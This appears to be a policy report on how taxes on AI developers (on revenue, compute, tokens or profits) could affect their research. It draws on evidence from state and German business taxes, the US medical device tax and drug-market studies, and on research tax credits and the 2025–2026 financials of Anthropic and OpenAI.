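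The study has gaps that matter for AI. A company that operates in several states divides its taxable profit among them, so the researchers could not tell exactly how much tax each inventor's employer paid. This probably makes the measured effect too small. They also could not count people whom taxes discouraged from becoming inventors. And patents are a poor record of AI research, because companies keep much of it secret or publish it without patenting.

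Taxes on personal income had a different pattern. Most of their effect came from inventors producing less, rather than from inventors leaving.

### Companies on either side of a state border

A state may raise taxes because its economy is weak, and a weak economy could itself reduce research. Mukherjee, Singh and Žaldokas (2015), in *Do Corporate Taxes Hinder Innovation?*, dealt with this by comparing companies in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. These companies face much the same local economy, but only those on one side face the tax rise.

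The study covers American listed companies from 1990 to 2006, when states raised taxes 32 times and cut them 51 times. Across the whole sample, a tax rise of 1.5 percentage points reduced a company's patents by about 4% within two years. Research spending fell by 2.3% after an average rise of 1.1 percentage points. In the border comparison, two thirds of the affected companies filed about one fewer patent each. HKUST (2017), the researchers' university, puts the overall drop at 5%.

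To test the result, the researchers randomly reassigned each tax change to a bordering state that had not made it, and repeated this 5,000 times. These imaginary tax rises almost never produced an effect as large as the real ones. In a later summary, Mukherjee, Singh and Žaldokas (2017) add that the border result holds when the same party governs both states, and when they use only tax changes that old newspaper reports show were unexpected.

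The border comparison can still overstate how much invention the world lost. Suppose an inventor who files one patent a year leaves a company in Pennsylvania for a rival in New Jersey. The gap between the two companies grows by two patents a year, although the inventor is as productive as before. This may have happened, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that tax rises led a significant number of inventors to leave their employers.

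The whole decline in patenting after a tax rise came from companies with higher marginal tax rates, averaging 29.6%. The marginal tax rate is the tax a company would pay on one more dollar of profit. The third of companies with the lowest rates, averaging 7.7%, did not cut their patenting, and some evidence suggests that they gained at the expense of others.

Developers that make no profit, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, resemble the bottom third. A higher profit tax could still discourage them if they expect large profits later, and Mukherjee and colleagues make the same point about young companies with promising projects.

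Tax cuts had little effect at first. The number of major new products fell by 5.1% in the first year after a tax rise, but did not increase until the fourth year after a tax cut, when it rose by 3.4%. One explanation is that a company can lose researchers quickly but needs years to build a new team. If that also holds in AI, a temporary tax could reduce research for longer than the tax lasts.

Economists disagree about whether tax cuts or tax rises affect innovation more. Atanassov and Liu, who studied much the same period as Mukherjee and colleagues, found that cuts mattered more. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Can Corporate Income Tax Cuts Stimulate Innovation?* (2019), their study considers only cuts of at least one percentage point and assigns each company to the state its annual report mentions most often, rather than the state of its headquarters. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute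 the difference to statistical methods and their own longer list of tax changes. Both studies found that state taxes affect patenting, but the evidence that rises do harm is stronger than the evidence that cuts work more slowly than rises.

Mukherjee and colleagues also warn against applying their results to dramatic tax changes. The rates in their data moved by only a few percentage points, so this evidence doesn't show what a 50% levy would do.

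### Small firms in German towns

Every German municipality sets its own tax on business profits, averaging about 17%, which companies pay on top of the federal one. In *Profit Taxation, R&D Spending, and Innovation*, Lichter, Löffler and colleagues (2022) studied about 7,300 changes to these local rates between 1987 and 2013, more than 90% of which were increases. They used a survey conducted every two years, which aims to cover every business site in Germany that does research, to compare sites where the tax rose with others in the same commuting area and broad sector.

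Each additional percentage point of tax reduced a site's research spending by about 8% and its patents by about 4%. The fall in spending built up over two years and lasted for the rest of the eight years studied. Few sites moved to another town, and including the ones that moved barely changed the result, so relocation explains much less of the fall here than in the American states.

The taxed companies cut in-house research but not the research they paid others to do, perhaps because long contracts are hard to change. They cut technicians and other support staff, but the number of scientists and engineers did not fall. Companies that appeared to have trouble borrowing made deeper cuts, and those that did more basic research made smaller ones. A frontier developer might likewise keep its researchers and cut the compute for their experiments, unless it had already committed to paying for the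 chips.

In total, companies spent 34 cents less on research for each extra euro of tax that municipalities collected. This figure does not include what the lost research would have been worth to anyone else.

To compare their result with those for research tax credits, Lichter and colleagues convert it into an elasticity of −2.45 with respect to the user cost, the return that research must earn to break even. They calculate the user cost as r/(1 − τ), where r is the return before tax (7%) and τ is the total tax rate on profit (32%). This formula allows no deduction for research, but companies can usually deduct researchers' wages immediately, which limits how much a tax increase raises the user cost.

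The conversion also appears to mix two tax rates. It uses percentage changes in the 17% local tax for the response of research, but percentage changes in the 32% total tax for the change in user cost. Measured consistently, one more percentage point of tax raises this user cost by about 1.5%, so an 8% fall in research would imply an elasticity of about −5. The 8% figure is safer to quote because it doesn't depend on the conversion.

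It is still far larger than the American effect, probably in large part because of the kind of company in the data. The median site had six research staff and spent about €350,000 a year on research, according to Lichter and colleagues' online appendix. About 96% of the companies surveyed had only one research site, and the researchers left out the rest. A company like that can't easily shift profits or research to another town. Germany also had no research tax credit until 2020, so nothing in the tax system offset the rise. Google can shift both profits and research and can claim research credits, so it would be a mistake to apply the 8% to it.

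The published version of the study, Lichter, Löffler and colleagues (2025), covers more than 10,000 local tax changes and adds federal reforms. One test uses the federal tax cut of 2008, which lowered the total rate by about nine points in most towns but by about eight in those with the highest local taxes. Town councils did not choose the size of this cut, so using it removes one possible source of error. The published version still shows that research spending and patents both fall substantially when taxes rise.

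### The tax on medical devices

The closest precedent for a small tax on AI revenue is the 2.3% tax the United States charged on medical devices. Congress created it in the Affordable Care Act of 2010 to help expand health insurance coverage. Supporters argued that device makers could afford the tax because newly insured patients would buy more of their products.

From January 2013, manufacturers and importers paid a tax of 2.3% on the wholesale price of medical devices such as pacemakers, artificial joints and surgical tools. Exports were exempt, and so were products that people buy for themselves in shops, such as glasses and hearing aids. CBPP, a think tank that opposed repeal, pointed out that moving a factory abroad would not have avoided the tax, because it applied equally to imports and American products.

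The industry warned that it would have to cut research and jobs. Schmutz and Santerre (2013) made one of the gloomier forecasts in *Examining the link between cash flow, market value, and research*. They estimated from data on device companies from 1962 to 2008 that a 1% fall in a company's cash flow reduced its research spending the next year by 0.58%. They predicted that the tax would reduce research spending by about $4 billion and cause a loss of human life valued at $20 billion or more over its first ten years.

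The Congressional Research Service's *The Medical Device Excise Tax* predicted a much smaller effect. It estimated that output and employment would fall by no more than 0.2%, because the rate was low, about half of the industry's output was exempt, and patients' demand for health care responds little to price. Because demand responds so little, it also predicted that buyers would bear most of the tax. Forecasts of job losses ranged from 1,200 to 43,000.

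Congress suspended the medical device tax at the end of 2015 and extended the suspension in 2018. The industry and its allies kept campaigning against it. In December 2019, the Tax Foundation predicted that more than 21,000 jobs would be lost if the tax came back, according to *Tax Foundation, AdvaMed Warn Return of Device Tax Will Cost Jobs* (Mezher, 2019). Congress repealed the tax that month, so companies paid it for only three years.

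Two studies of the medical device excise tax reached conflicting conclusions. Lee (2018), in *Impact of the excise tax on firm R&D and performance*, compared device makers with other high-tech companies from 2006 to 2015 and found that the tax reduced device makers' research spending, sales, margins and earnings. Huston, Wang and Wang, in *The Impact of Non-Income Taxes on Corporate Tax Avoidance*, compared device makers with other medical companies from 2010 to 2017 and found no significant fall in research, capital spending, employment, sales or profit.

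The choice of comparison group could explain the disagreement. If other high-tech companies grew quickly after 2012 for other reasons, device makers would have fallen behind them even without the tax, and Lee would have wrongly attributed the gap to it. The comparison with other medical companies could instead hide an effect of the tax, because the Affordable Care Act also imposed taxes and fees on many of those companies, which may have reduced their research too. Huston and colleagues' data also begin in the year the law passed. If device makers started cutting research as soon as they knew the tax was coming, the data for the period before the tax already include some of the cuts.

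The size of the effect Lee found is also hard to judge, because Iowa State University's *Tax hurts investment in medical device research and development* (2018) gives the fall in research spending as $34 million without saying whether this is a total or an average per company. A total of $34 million would be trivial for an industry that spends billions on research, but an average loss of that size per company would be serious.

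The tax may have had an effect on research that went undetected. Half of output was exempt, so the tax came to little more than 1% of the industry's sales, and ordinary swings in research budgets could easily hide its effect. Still, the evidence fits poorly with the more pessimistic forecasts. Schmutz and Santerre's estimate applies only if the tax reduces a company's cash flow, and Huston and colleagues found no sign of lower profits. They conclude that device makers generally passed the cost on to customers, who kept buying.

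Investors had expected the device tax to do more harm than it did. When the government published the final rules, device makers' shares fell and analysts cut their forecasts. Both rose on news of the suspension. Meanwhile, the stronger companies found ways to reduce their income tax and kept using them after the device tax stopped, so they may even have profited from the episode.

Many device makers also had money to spare. Bloomberg Law's *Medical-Device Makers Face Hurdles Despite Tax Repeal* (2019) reports that in the year before repeal, companies in one global index of device makers spent $20 billion on research and more than $24 billion on dividends and share buybacks. Such companies can pay a small tax by returning less to shareholders. Google could do the same, but a loss-making AI developer could not.

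### Smaller expected markets for new drugs

Economists' best measurements of how research responds to expected sales come from the drug industry. Like AI developers, drug companies spend heavily before the first sale, and each additional sale then costs them relatively little.

In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) used the ageing of the American population to study how market size affects the number of new drugs. As the baby boomers grew older, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take expanded, while the market for drugs that younger people take shrank. Drug companies did not cause these changes, so any difference in the number of new drugs is likely to be a response to market size. Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1% larger market led to 4% to 6% more new drugs.

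Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, used newer data and better methods and arrived at 0.23%. They estimate that it takes about $2.5 billion of extra revenue to produce one more new drug.

If expected sales fell by 3%, the number of new drugs would fall by 12% to 18% on the first estimate and by 0.7% on the second. The smaller figure is easier to believe because it fits the cost of developing a drug, then around $1 billion, plus the cost of making and selling it. The larger one implies that a 10% smaller market would lead to about half as many new drugs, which seems too strong an effect for an industry in which many drugs earn far more than they cost.

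Neither study is about a tax, and a 3% tax reduces a company's expected sales by 3% only if the company cannot raise its prices. The studies also count finished drugs, most of which took a decade or more to develop. AI companies plan over much shorter periods, so they could respond faster.

### South Korea's smaller credit for automation

In 2017 the South Korean government announced that it would reduce a tax credit for companies that invest in automated equipment. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, although it only reduced a subsidy. The reduction was at most two percentage points. For a large company buying a $1 million machine, a cut from 3% to 1% lowered the credit from $30,000 to $10,000, which in effect made the machine 2% more expensive.

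Faivre and Cen cite an evaluation suggesting that the policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs, but that result does not show what happened to research. The credit went to companies that buy robots, so the effect on innovation would depend mainly on whether the companies that design robots sold fewer and then did less research.

### The estimates compared

The published elasticities are hard to compare because some give the response to a 1% change in the tax rate, and others to a 1% change in the profit a company keeps or the sales it expects. The last column of the table puts them in simpler terms, using the average tax rates in each study.

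| Study | What changed | What responded | Elasticity | In simpler terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akcigit and colleagues | Share of profit kept | Patents in a state | 1.3 to 2.8 | One more point of tax: 2% to 5% fewer |
| Akcigit and colleagues | Share of profit kept | Patents per company inventor | 0.49 | One more point of tax: 0.9% fewer |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Total US profit tax rate | Patents per company | −0.6 | One more point of tax: 2.7% fewer |
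| Mukherjee and colleagues | Total US profit tax rate | Research spending | −0.47 | One more point of tax: 2.1% less |
| Lichter and colleagues | German local tax rate | Research spending | −1.15 | One more point of tax: 8% less |
| Lichter and colleagues | German local tax rate | Patents per site | −0.65 | One more point of tax: 4% fewer |
| Schmutz and Santerre | Device makers' cash flow | Research spending | 0.58 | 1% less cash: 0.6% less |
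| Dubois and colleagues | Expected market | New drugs | 0.23 | 1% smaller market: 0.2% fewer |
| Acemoglu and Linn | Expected market | New drugs | 4 to 6 | 1% smaller market: 4% to 6% fewer |

The estimate for company inventors is the most useful for judging a higher federal tax on profits, because it leaves out most of the movement between states. It suggests a modest loss of research at a profitable company such as Google. The loss would probably be smaller at a company without profits, at least until it expected some. The German estimate covers small firms with a single site and few ways to reduce their tax, so it may be a better guide to an AI start-up than to a frontier developer.

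The medical device tax is the closest match in form and size to a 2% or 3% tax on revenue or tokens. It gives some reassurance, but less than it first appears to, because device makers could pass the tax on when insurers and hospitals were paying for products that patients needed. AI customers may have more alternatives, including open-weight models they run themselves, which the tax might not cover. If developers have to bear the tax, the drug studies become more relevant. The estimate by Dubois and colleagues would again imply a small loss, while the cash-flow estimate implies a larger one for a developer that can't easily raise more money.

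Irwin and colleagues rate the risk to innovation as high for taxes on corporations and compute, and low for a tax on tokens. These ratings are their own judgement. The device tax offers some support for the low rating, although Irwin and colleagues would tax only tokens that go to final consumers, a narrower base than in the American proposals. The high rating for a corporation tax fits the results for single states and towns better than the results for the whole United States.

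The evidence is weakest for the taxes that would change a frontier developer's costs or ownership most. South Korea's cut to its tax credit made equipment more expensive, as a compute tax would, but the cut was tiny and the study of it looked at jobs rather than research. None of these studies covers a government taking half of a company's shares.

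## How do existing research tax breaks affect AI companies?

Any new tax on AI would add to a federal income tax that already gives generous breaks for research and computing equipment. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law in July 2025, lets companies deduct the full cost of research done in the United States, and of most equipment, in the year they pay for it. A separate research credit, created in 1981, directly reduces their tax bill. These breaks save Google and Microsoft billions of dollars a year but are worth much less to a developer with no taxable profit.

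### The rules on research, chips and servers

Section 174A of the tax code lets companies immediately deduct the cost of American research, including researchers' pay, software development and the compute they rent for experiments. From 2022 to 2024, companies had to spread these deductions over five years, but a 2025 law permanently restored immediate deduction (KPMG, 2025). American companies must still spread deductions for research abroad over 15 years, under the older section 174. At a tax rate of 21% and a discount rate of 8%, a dollar of research abroad costs about 11% more after tax than a dollar of research at home.

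A company normally deducts the cost of a server over six tax years. Bonus depreciation under Section 168(k) lets it deduct the full cost in the first year for equipment acquired after 19 January 2025. BDO's *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know* lists AI hardware, electrical systems and cooling among the parts of a data centre that can qualify. The gain is modest because the company deducts the same total, only sooner. On the assumptions above, the after-tax cost of a dollar's worth of chips falls from 82 cents to 79 cents.

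The section 41 research credit covers four types of spending: wages, supplies, contract research and computer rental. According to KPMG's guide to credit audits, the work must also be a process of experimentation meant to resolve a technical uncertainty, and research after commercial production doesn't count. Under the regulations in the eCFR, using computers does not in itself make something research. Testing a new way to train a model would probably qualify, while using a finished model to answer customers' requests would not.

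A developer can't claim the research credit for chips it owns, because the law excludes equipment that companies depreciate, but it might be able to claim the electricity that runs them. The IRS regulation *Qualified research expenses* normally treats a building's utilities as overhead. However, a company can count extra electricity if it shows that the special character of its research required it. The regulation gives laser and nuclear research as examples, and a developer could make the same argument for a training run in its own data centre.

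Companies can choose a simplified version of the credit, which equals 14% of the amount by which this year's qualifying spending exceeds half the average of the previous three years. A developer that spends $10 billion this year after averaging $4 billion would exceed the $2 billion threshold by $8 billion and earn a credit of $1.12 billion.

An extra dollar of research earns a credit of 14 cents, but the company's benefit is only about 6 cents after two adjustments. First, the extra dollar raises the average research spending used to calculate the credit for the next three years, which reduces the credit by about 2.3 cents in each of them. Second, the company must either accept a smaller credit or reduce its research deduction by the amount of the credit, as Crowe's *IRS Revises Form 6765 Instructions for OBBBA* describes.

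### Does rented compute qualify for the credit?

Frontier developers spend heavily to use other companies' chips. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 and that close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. The part of this money that paid for serving customers would not qualify for research tax breaks, and whether the rest qualifies depends on a 1989 regulation.

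The statute allows the research credit for payments to another person "for the right to use computers" in research. The Treasury's regulation also requires that someone else own and operate the computer, that it be located away from the company's premises, and that the company not be its "primary user". The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot* points out that the Treasury has never revised these tests or defined "primary user". When the Treasury wrote them, many companies shared one mainframe through terminals, and it was easy to identify which machine was the computer.

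Whether a developer that reserves 50,000 chips in a cloud provider's data centre gets the credit depends on what counts as the computer. It gets no credit if the computer is each chip or server, because it is the only user, but it qualifies if the computer is the provider's whole cloud, which has thousands of customers. In 2014, a contributor to The Tax Adviser argued that renting cloud servers is the modern equivalent of leasing a computer in the 1980s. This is convincing for a small firm that shares servers, but less so for a developer that takes over an entire site.

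OpenAI asked the Treasury in June 2026 to modernise the rule. Andrew Leahey, a law professor, supported the request in Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026). Leahey argues that the primary-user test exists to stop a company from renting its own computer back to itself, and that AI companies reserve capacity for ordinary security and performance reasons. Leahey would presume that a company is buying a service if the provider owns, runs and houses the equipment. The Treasury could overturn that presumption if, for instance, the customer bears the risk of the hardware losing value.

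That exception could apply to the largest developers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) estimates that Anthropic has made compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. A developer that promises to pay for chips over most of their useful life bears much of the risk that better ones will appear, even if it doesn't legally own the chips.

Under the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *26 USC 41*, a company also cannot count its computer rental costs to the extent that it earns money by renting out substantially identical equipment. A developer that paid $10 billion to rent chips and earned $2 billion by renting out substantially identical ones could count at most $8 billion. Congress left most other details to the Treasury, which could grant OpenAI's request without a new law.

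### The after-tax cost of a dollar of research

The table shows what a dollar of American research spending costs after federal tax for a developer that pays tax now, one that will start paying in five years, and one that never makes a taxable profit. It uses the simplified credit, a 21% tax rate and an 8% discount rate, and leaves out state taxes.

| One dollar spent on | Pays tax now | First pays tax in five years | Never pays tax |
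|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's pay | $0.73 | $0.82 | $1.00 |
| Rented compute, if the credit covers it | $0.73 | $0.82 | $1.00 |
| Rented compute, if it does not | $0.79 | $0.86 | $1.00 |
| Owned chips | $0.79 | $0.86 | $1.00 |

For a company that pays tax now, most of the tax savings on research come from the deduction, which saves 21 cents per dollar spent but leaves the user cost at 1. Only the credit is a subsidy, because it lowers the user cost of a researcher's pay to about 0.92.

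The developer that starts paying tax in five years has to carry its deductions and credits forward until then, and a dollar of tax saved in five years is worth 68 cents today. Bonus depreciation gives this developer no extra benefit, since it couldn't use any of the deductions for its chips before the fifth year anyway.

Renting chips can get around this problem. Microsoft can deduct the cost of the chips immediately and charge a loss-making customer less to use them. How much of the saving Microsoft passes on depends on competition between cloud providers, and it may keep most of the saving when chips are scarce.

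### What the largest AI investors saved in 2025

The companies that pay for most of the chips and data centres are very profitable. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion of federal tax breaks in 2025, as Ramzanali noted from figures by the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a think tank that wants companies to pay more tax. ITEP counts as a tax break the gap between 21% of a company's American profit and the federal income tax it paid. ITEP's *Corporate Tax Avoidance* gives these later figures for four of the five, in billions of dollars:

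| Company | US profit | Tax rate paid | Total saved | From depreciation | From research expensing | From research credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 144.4 | 7.9% | 19.0 | 3.3 | Not listed | 2.1 |
| Microsoft | 100.9 | 2.4% | 18.7 | 12.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | 89.0 | 1.4% | 17.5 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Meta | 79.4 | 3.6% | 13.9 | 4.9 | 12.6 | 3.9 |

The last three columns don't add up to the total because companies also use other breaks, such as deductions for staff stock options and a lower rate on income from foreign sales of products based on their inventions, and because some rules raise their tax. Microsoft's figures are for its fiscal year 2026. *Microsoft Reports a 2.44 Percent Federal Tax Rate* (Gardner 2026) points out that the company does not disclose how much of its depreciation relates to AI.

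Supporters of the 2025 law object to calling these tax breaks a subsidy. York's *Here's Why Corporate Taxes May Appear Lower After the OBBBA*, published by the Tax Foundation, argues that expensing mainly changes when companies take their deductions. The Tax Foundation expects permanent bonus depreciation to cost the government $66.3 billion in its first year but $21.5 billion in its tenth, as companies run out of old deductions. Michel's *The "Windfall" Narrative Around OBBBA Expensing Misses the Point* argues that expensing is neither a loophole nor a special break, because companies do pay for their investments up front. Amazon made the same point about its own tax bill, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Leverages New Tax Laws to Fuel AI Buildout*.

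In *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes*, Wamhoff and Gardner (2026) accept that accelerated depreciation in theory changes only when a company pays tax. But they argue that a company that keeps investing can put off the tax indefinitely, which is in effect an interest-free loan from the government.

Both descriptions are accurate, and the loan is fairly easy to value. If a company buys $10 billion of chips every year, after a few years it will have put off about $3.8 billion of tax compared with ordinary depreciation, and it won't have to repay this until it buys fewer chips. At 8%, it saves about $300 million a year in interest, or 3% of what it spends on chips. Each dollar spent on chips lowers the first year's tax bill by an extra 16.8 cents, but the company pays most of this back through higher taxes later, leaving a lasting gain of 2.6 cents. Figures like Microsoft's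 $12 billion therefore overstate the subsidy several times over. The research credits are smaller in the table, but their full value is a subsidy because companies never pay them back.

Meta's $12.6 billion should be interpreted differently because the 2025 law let companies take deductions they had been forced to postpone in 2022 through 2024. Wamhoff and Gardner object that this could not encourage research the companies had already done. Meta did get cash sooner, but that matters little to a company that can borrow easily.

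Large companies also face a minimum tax of 15% on the profits they report to shareholders, though Congress reduced its effect by exempting accelerated depreciation. Meta reported that the tax would cancel about $16 billion of its savings from the 2025 law, but a later Treasury proposal may restore most of that amount.

Opposition to the breaks crosses party lines. Leddy reported that Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute opposes blocking data centres but would end the subsidies for them, because he thinks demand is strong enough that companies would build them anyway. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) cited research that bonus depreciation had little effect on overall business investment. Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* finds that it does raise investment, particularly at small companies and those short of money. If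 it mostly affects small companies, it is an expensive way to increase chip purchases by large ones such as Microsoft. The Joint Committee on Taxation (2025), which estimates costs for Congress, put the cost of bonus depreciation across the whole economy at $362.7 billion over ten years.

### Do research tax breaks lead to more research?

The best evidence on research tax breaks comes from a change in British law. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) examines Britain's 2008 decision to raise the asset limit for its more generous tax relief from €43 million to €86 million. Companies just under the new limit gained the better relief, while otherwise similar companies just over it did not. To exclude companies that had shrunk on purpose to qualify, the study sorted companies by their assets in the year before the change.

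The companies that gained the tax relief did more research and filed more patents, and the effect lasted up to seven years. A 1% fall in the cost of research led them to do at least 1.1% more of it. Other companies working on similar technologies also patented more, which is direct evidence of spillovers.

The American credit lowers the after-tax cost of qualifying research by about 8%, so the British result would imply roughly 9% more research. That estimate is probably too high for a frontier developer. The companies near the British limit were medium-sized, and Dechezleprêtre and colleagues think they responded strongly because many had trouble raising money. A developer that has raised tens of billions of dollars is more likely to be short of chips, electricity or good researchers, and a credit doesn't increase the supply of those in the short run.

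An American rule that took effect in 2022 made the tax treatment of research less generous. Companies could deduct only 10% of their domestic research costs in the first year, 20% in each of the next four years, and the last 10% in the sixth. This raised the cost of research by only about 4.5% in present value, but it had a much larger effect on cash. A company with $1 billion of sales and $1 billion of domestic research costs would have broken even, but in the first year it would have had a taxable profit of $900 million and owed $189 million in tax.

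*The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*, by Cowx, Lester and Nessa, found that after the change, research companies' tax payments rose sharply and the most research-intensive companies cut their research. This suggests that companies respond to immediate cash flow as well as to long-run cost. The evidence covers only a few years, and for most of that time companies had good reason to hope that Congress would reverse the rule, so a permanent change might have had a larger effect. OpenAI and other companies with very large losses could escape the extra tax altogether if their losses exceeded the deductions they had to postpone.

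Part of any increase in reported research may be other spending under a new label. China taxed companies at 15% instead of 25% if they spent enough on research, which for large companies meant 3% of sales. A company with sales of 1 billion yuan could cut its tax rate by ten points by raising its research spending from 29 million yuan to 30 million. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found an unusual number of companies just above the threshold, where reported administrative costs also dropped. They estimated that 24% of reported research was relabeled spending. The rest was real and raised productivity.

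The American credit has no such cliff, so companies have less incentive to relabel other spending as research. But frontier developers can relabel more easily than most companies, because the same chips can run experiments and answer customers' requests on the same day. If rented compute qualified for the credit, the tax authority would need usage records to tell the two uses apart.

### Companies without taxable profit

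A company can use the American research credit only against income tax it owes. If it owes none, it can carry the credit forward for up to 20 years. Small start-ups may set up to $500,000 of the credit a year against payroll taxes while their receipts are below $5 million.

A company can report a loss in its accounts and still owe tax. Anthropic's stock market filing showed $16.3 billion of revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing notes as Anthropic's shares rose, and that the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. A developer in that position may be close to owing tax, though immediate deductions for research and chips can keep its taxable profit low for years.

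Even after becoming profitable, a developer with large past losses could use little of its research credit at first. Suppose its first taxable profit is $2 billion, and it earns $885 million of research credits that year. It can set its old losses against 80% of the profit, which leaves $400 million and a tax bill of $84 million. It can use credits to pay roughly three quarters of that bill, or $63 million, and would have to keep the other $822 million for later years.

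Several countries pay loss-making companies cash for their research. Since April 2024, Britain's main scheme has given companies a taxable credit worth 20% of their qualifying research spending. For each pound of that spending, a profitable company keeps 15 pence after tax and a loss-making one receives a payment of 16.2 pence. Loss-making small companies that devote at least 30% of their spending to research can get almost 27 pence. Spending on rented cloud computing has qualified since 2023, regardless of who the primary user is.

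Britain caps the payment at £20,000 plus three times the company's payroll taxes. This stops sham companies without staff from claiming, but it also limits payments to developers that spend far more on compute than on people. A start-up that spent £10 million on pay and £200 million on rented compute, and owed £4 million in payroll taxes, would earn a credit of about £34 million but could receive only £12 million of it that year.

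Evidence from Canada suggests that a tax credit increases research more when it is paid in cash. *Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending* (Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe, 2020) studied a 2004 reform that let more small companies claim a generous credit. Research spending at the newly eligible companies rose by 17%, and it rose more at those that owed no tax and so received the credit as a refund. Many of these small private companies could not have borrowed the money. A frontier developer can usually raise it from investors, so a refund would affect its research plans less, though it would still be worth more than a credit the developer might use in ten years.

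OpenAI has also asked for help that would not depend on its profits. In 2025 it suggested extending a 35% credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). Companies can take that credit as a cash payment. On $10 billion of servers, the credit would be worth $3.5 billion, while bonus depreciation would give a company that pays tax a lasting gain of about $260 million.

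### Can a credit offset an AI tax?

A new research credit could in principle protect projects that a company is only just willing to do from a tax on revenue, and the combination would work much like a tax on profit. A project with $100 million of research costs, $195 million of costs to serve customers and $295 million of sales breaks even before the tax. It would owe $8.85 million under a 3% revenue tax, which a credit of 8.85 cents per dollar of research would exactly cancel. A more successful project with the same costs and $500 million of sales would owe $15 million and get back $8.85 million, so the government would still collect $6.15 million.

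Choosing the rate would be difficult because companies differ. If serving customers cost only $50 million, a credit of 4.5 cents per dollar of research would be enough, and one of 8.85 cents would subsidise the project. Companies that spend heavily on inference would need the largest credit per dollar of research, although they do the least research relative to their size.

Timing is a bigger obstacle for developers without taxable profit. They would owe the revenue tax immediately, but an ordinary section 41 credit reduces only income tax. If the developer above had to wait five years to use its $8.85 million credit, the credit would be worth $6 million today and the project would still lose money. Congress could solve this by letting companies subtract the credit from the AI tax, as it already lets start-ups do with payroll taxes. Wyden's October draft would instead withdraw research credits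 from data centres.

A research tax credit is a clumsier way to offset a compute tax than an exemption for research compute. Suppose a developer splits $100 million of research spending equally between wages and compute, and a 10% compute tax adds $5 million to its costs. A 10% credit on wages would return the $5 million, but each dollar of compute would still cost $1.10, while each dollar of wages would cost 90 cents. The developer would have a reason to hire more people and run fewer experiments. A 10% credit on research compute would avoid this, but it would only refund the tax, and an exemption would have the same effect with less paperwork. With either the compute credit or the exemption, developers would gain by describing inference as research.

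## How much could different taxes cut a frontier company's research?

A 3% tax on revenue would probably cut a well-funded frontier developer's research by 1% to 3%. This estimate starts from the accounts Anthropic published in late 2026, when it applied to go public, and from OpenAI's accounts for 2025, which a journalist obtained. Neither company's figures show how much it spends on research, so the calculation also uses a hypothetical company.

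### What the companies earn and spend

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Its total operating costs were $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme.

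OpenAI lost far more in 2025, with an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to capefearadvisors. The table also shows what a 3% tax on revenue would have cost each company, in billions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 17.0 | 13.1 |
| Operating costs | 17.0 | 17.5 | 34.0 |
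| Operating loss | 0.7 | 0.6 | 20.9 |
| 3% tax on revenue | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Tax as a share of costs | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.2% |

The tax's share of a company's costs is a better guide to how much the company would have to cut than the percentage the tax adds to its loss. The tax would have nearly doubled Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter, but it would have added less than 2% to OpenAI's loss for 2025. Anthropic's increase is much larger because the company is in better financial health. Its revenue almost covers its costs, so even a small tax can be large compared with its loss.

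In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That sum covers research and serving customers. A levy on research compute would have needed a rate of 5.5% to raise as much as the 3% revenue tax if all of the spending had gone to research, or 11% if half of it had.

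### Four taxes on a hypothetical company

Suppose a developer has revenue of $100 billion a year and spends $60 billion on research, of which $45 billion is compute and $15 billion is mostly researchers' pay. Serving its customers costs $40 billion, and sales staff and administration cost another $10 billion, so it loses $10 billion a year. This company probably spends a larger share of its revenue on research than Anthropic did in 2026, and a smaller share than OpenAI did in 2025.

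A 3% tax on revenue would take $3 billion. After paying to serve its customers, the company has $60 billion left from its sales, which is its reward for research. If the company can't raise its prices, the tax reduces that reward by 5%.

A tax on research compute would have to be about 6.7% to raise the same $3 billion. It would make research 5% more expensive without changing the reward. The company would therefore cut research by about as much as under the revenue tax, assuming that today's research later brings in sales and costs in the same proportions.

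A token tax on everything the company sells would be the same as the revenue tax. Irwin and colleagues would tax only sales to final consumers and add the tax to the customer's bill. If consumers provide $30 billion of the revenue, the rate would have to be about 11% to raise $3 billion.

A profit tax with expensing would raise nothing while the company makes losses. At a 21% rate, it would raise $3 billion only once the company had $14.3 billion of taxable profit after deducting the past losses the law allows.

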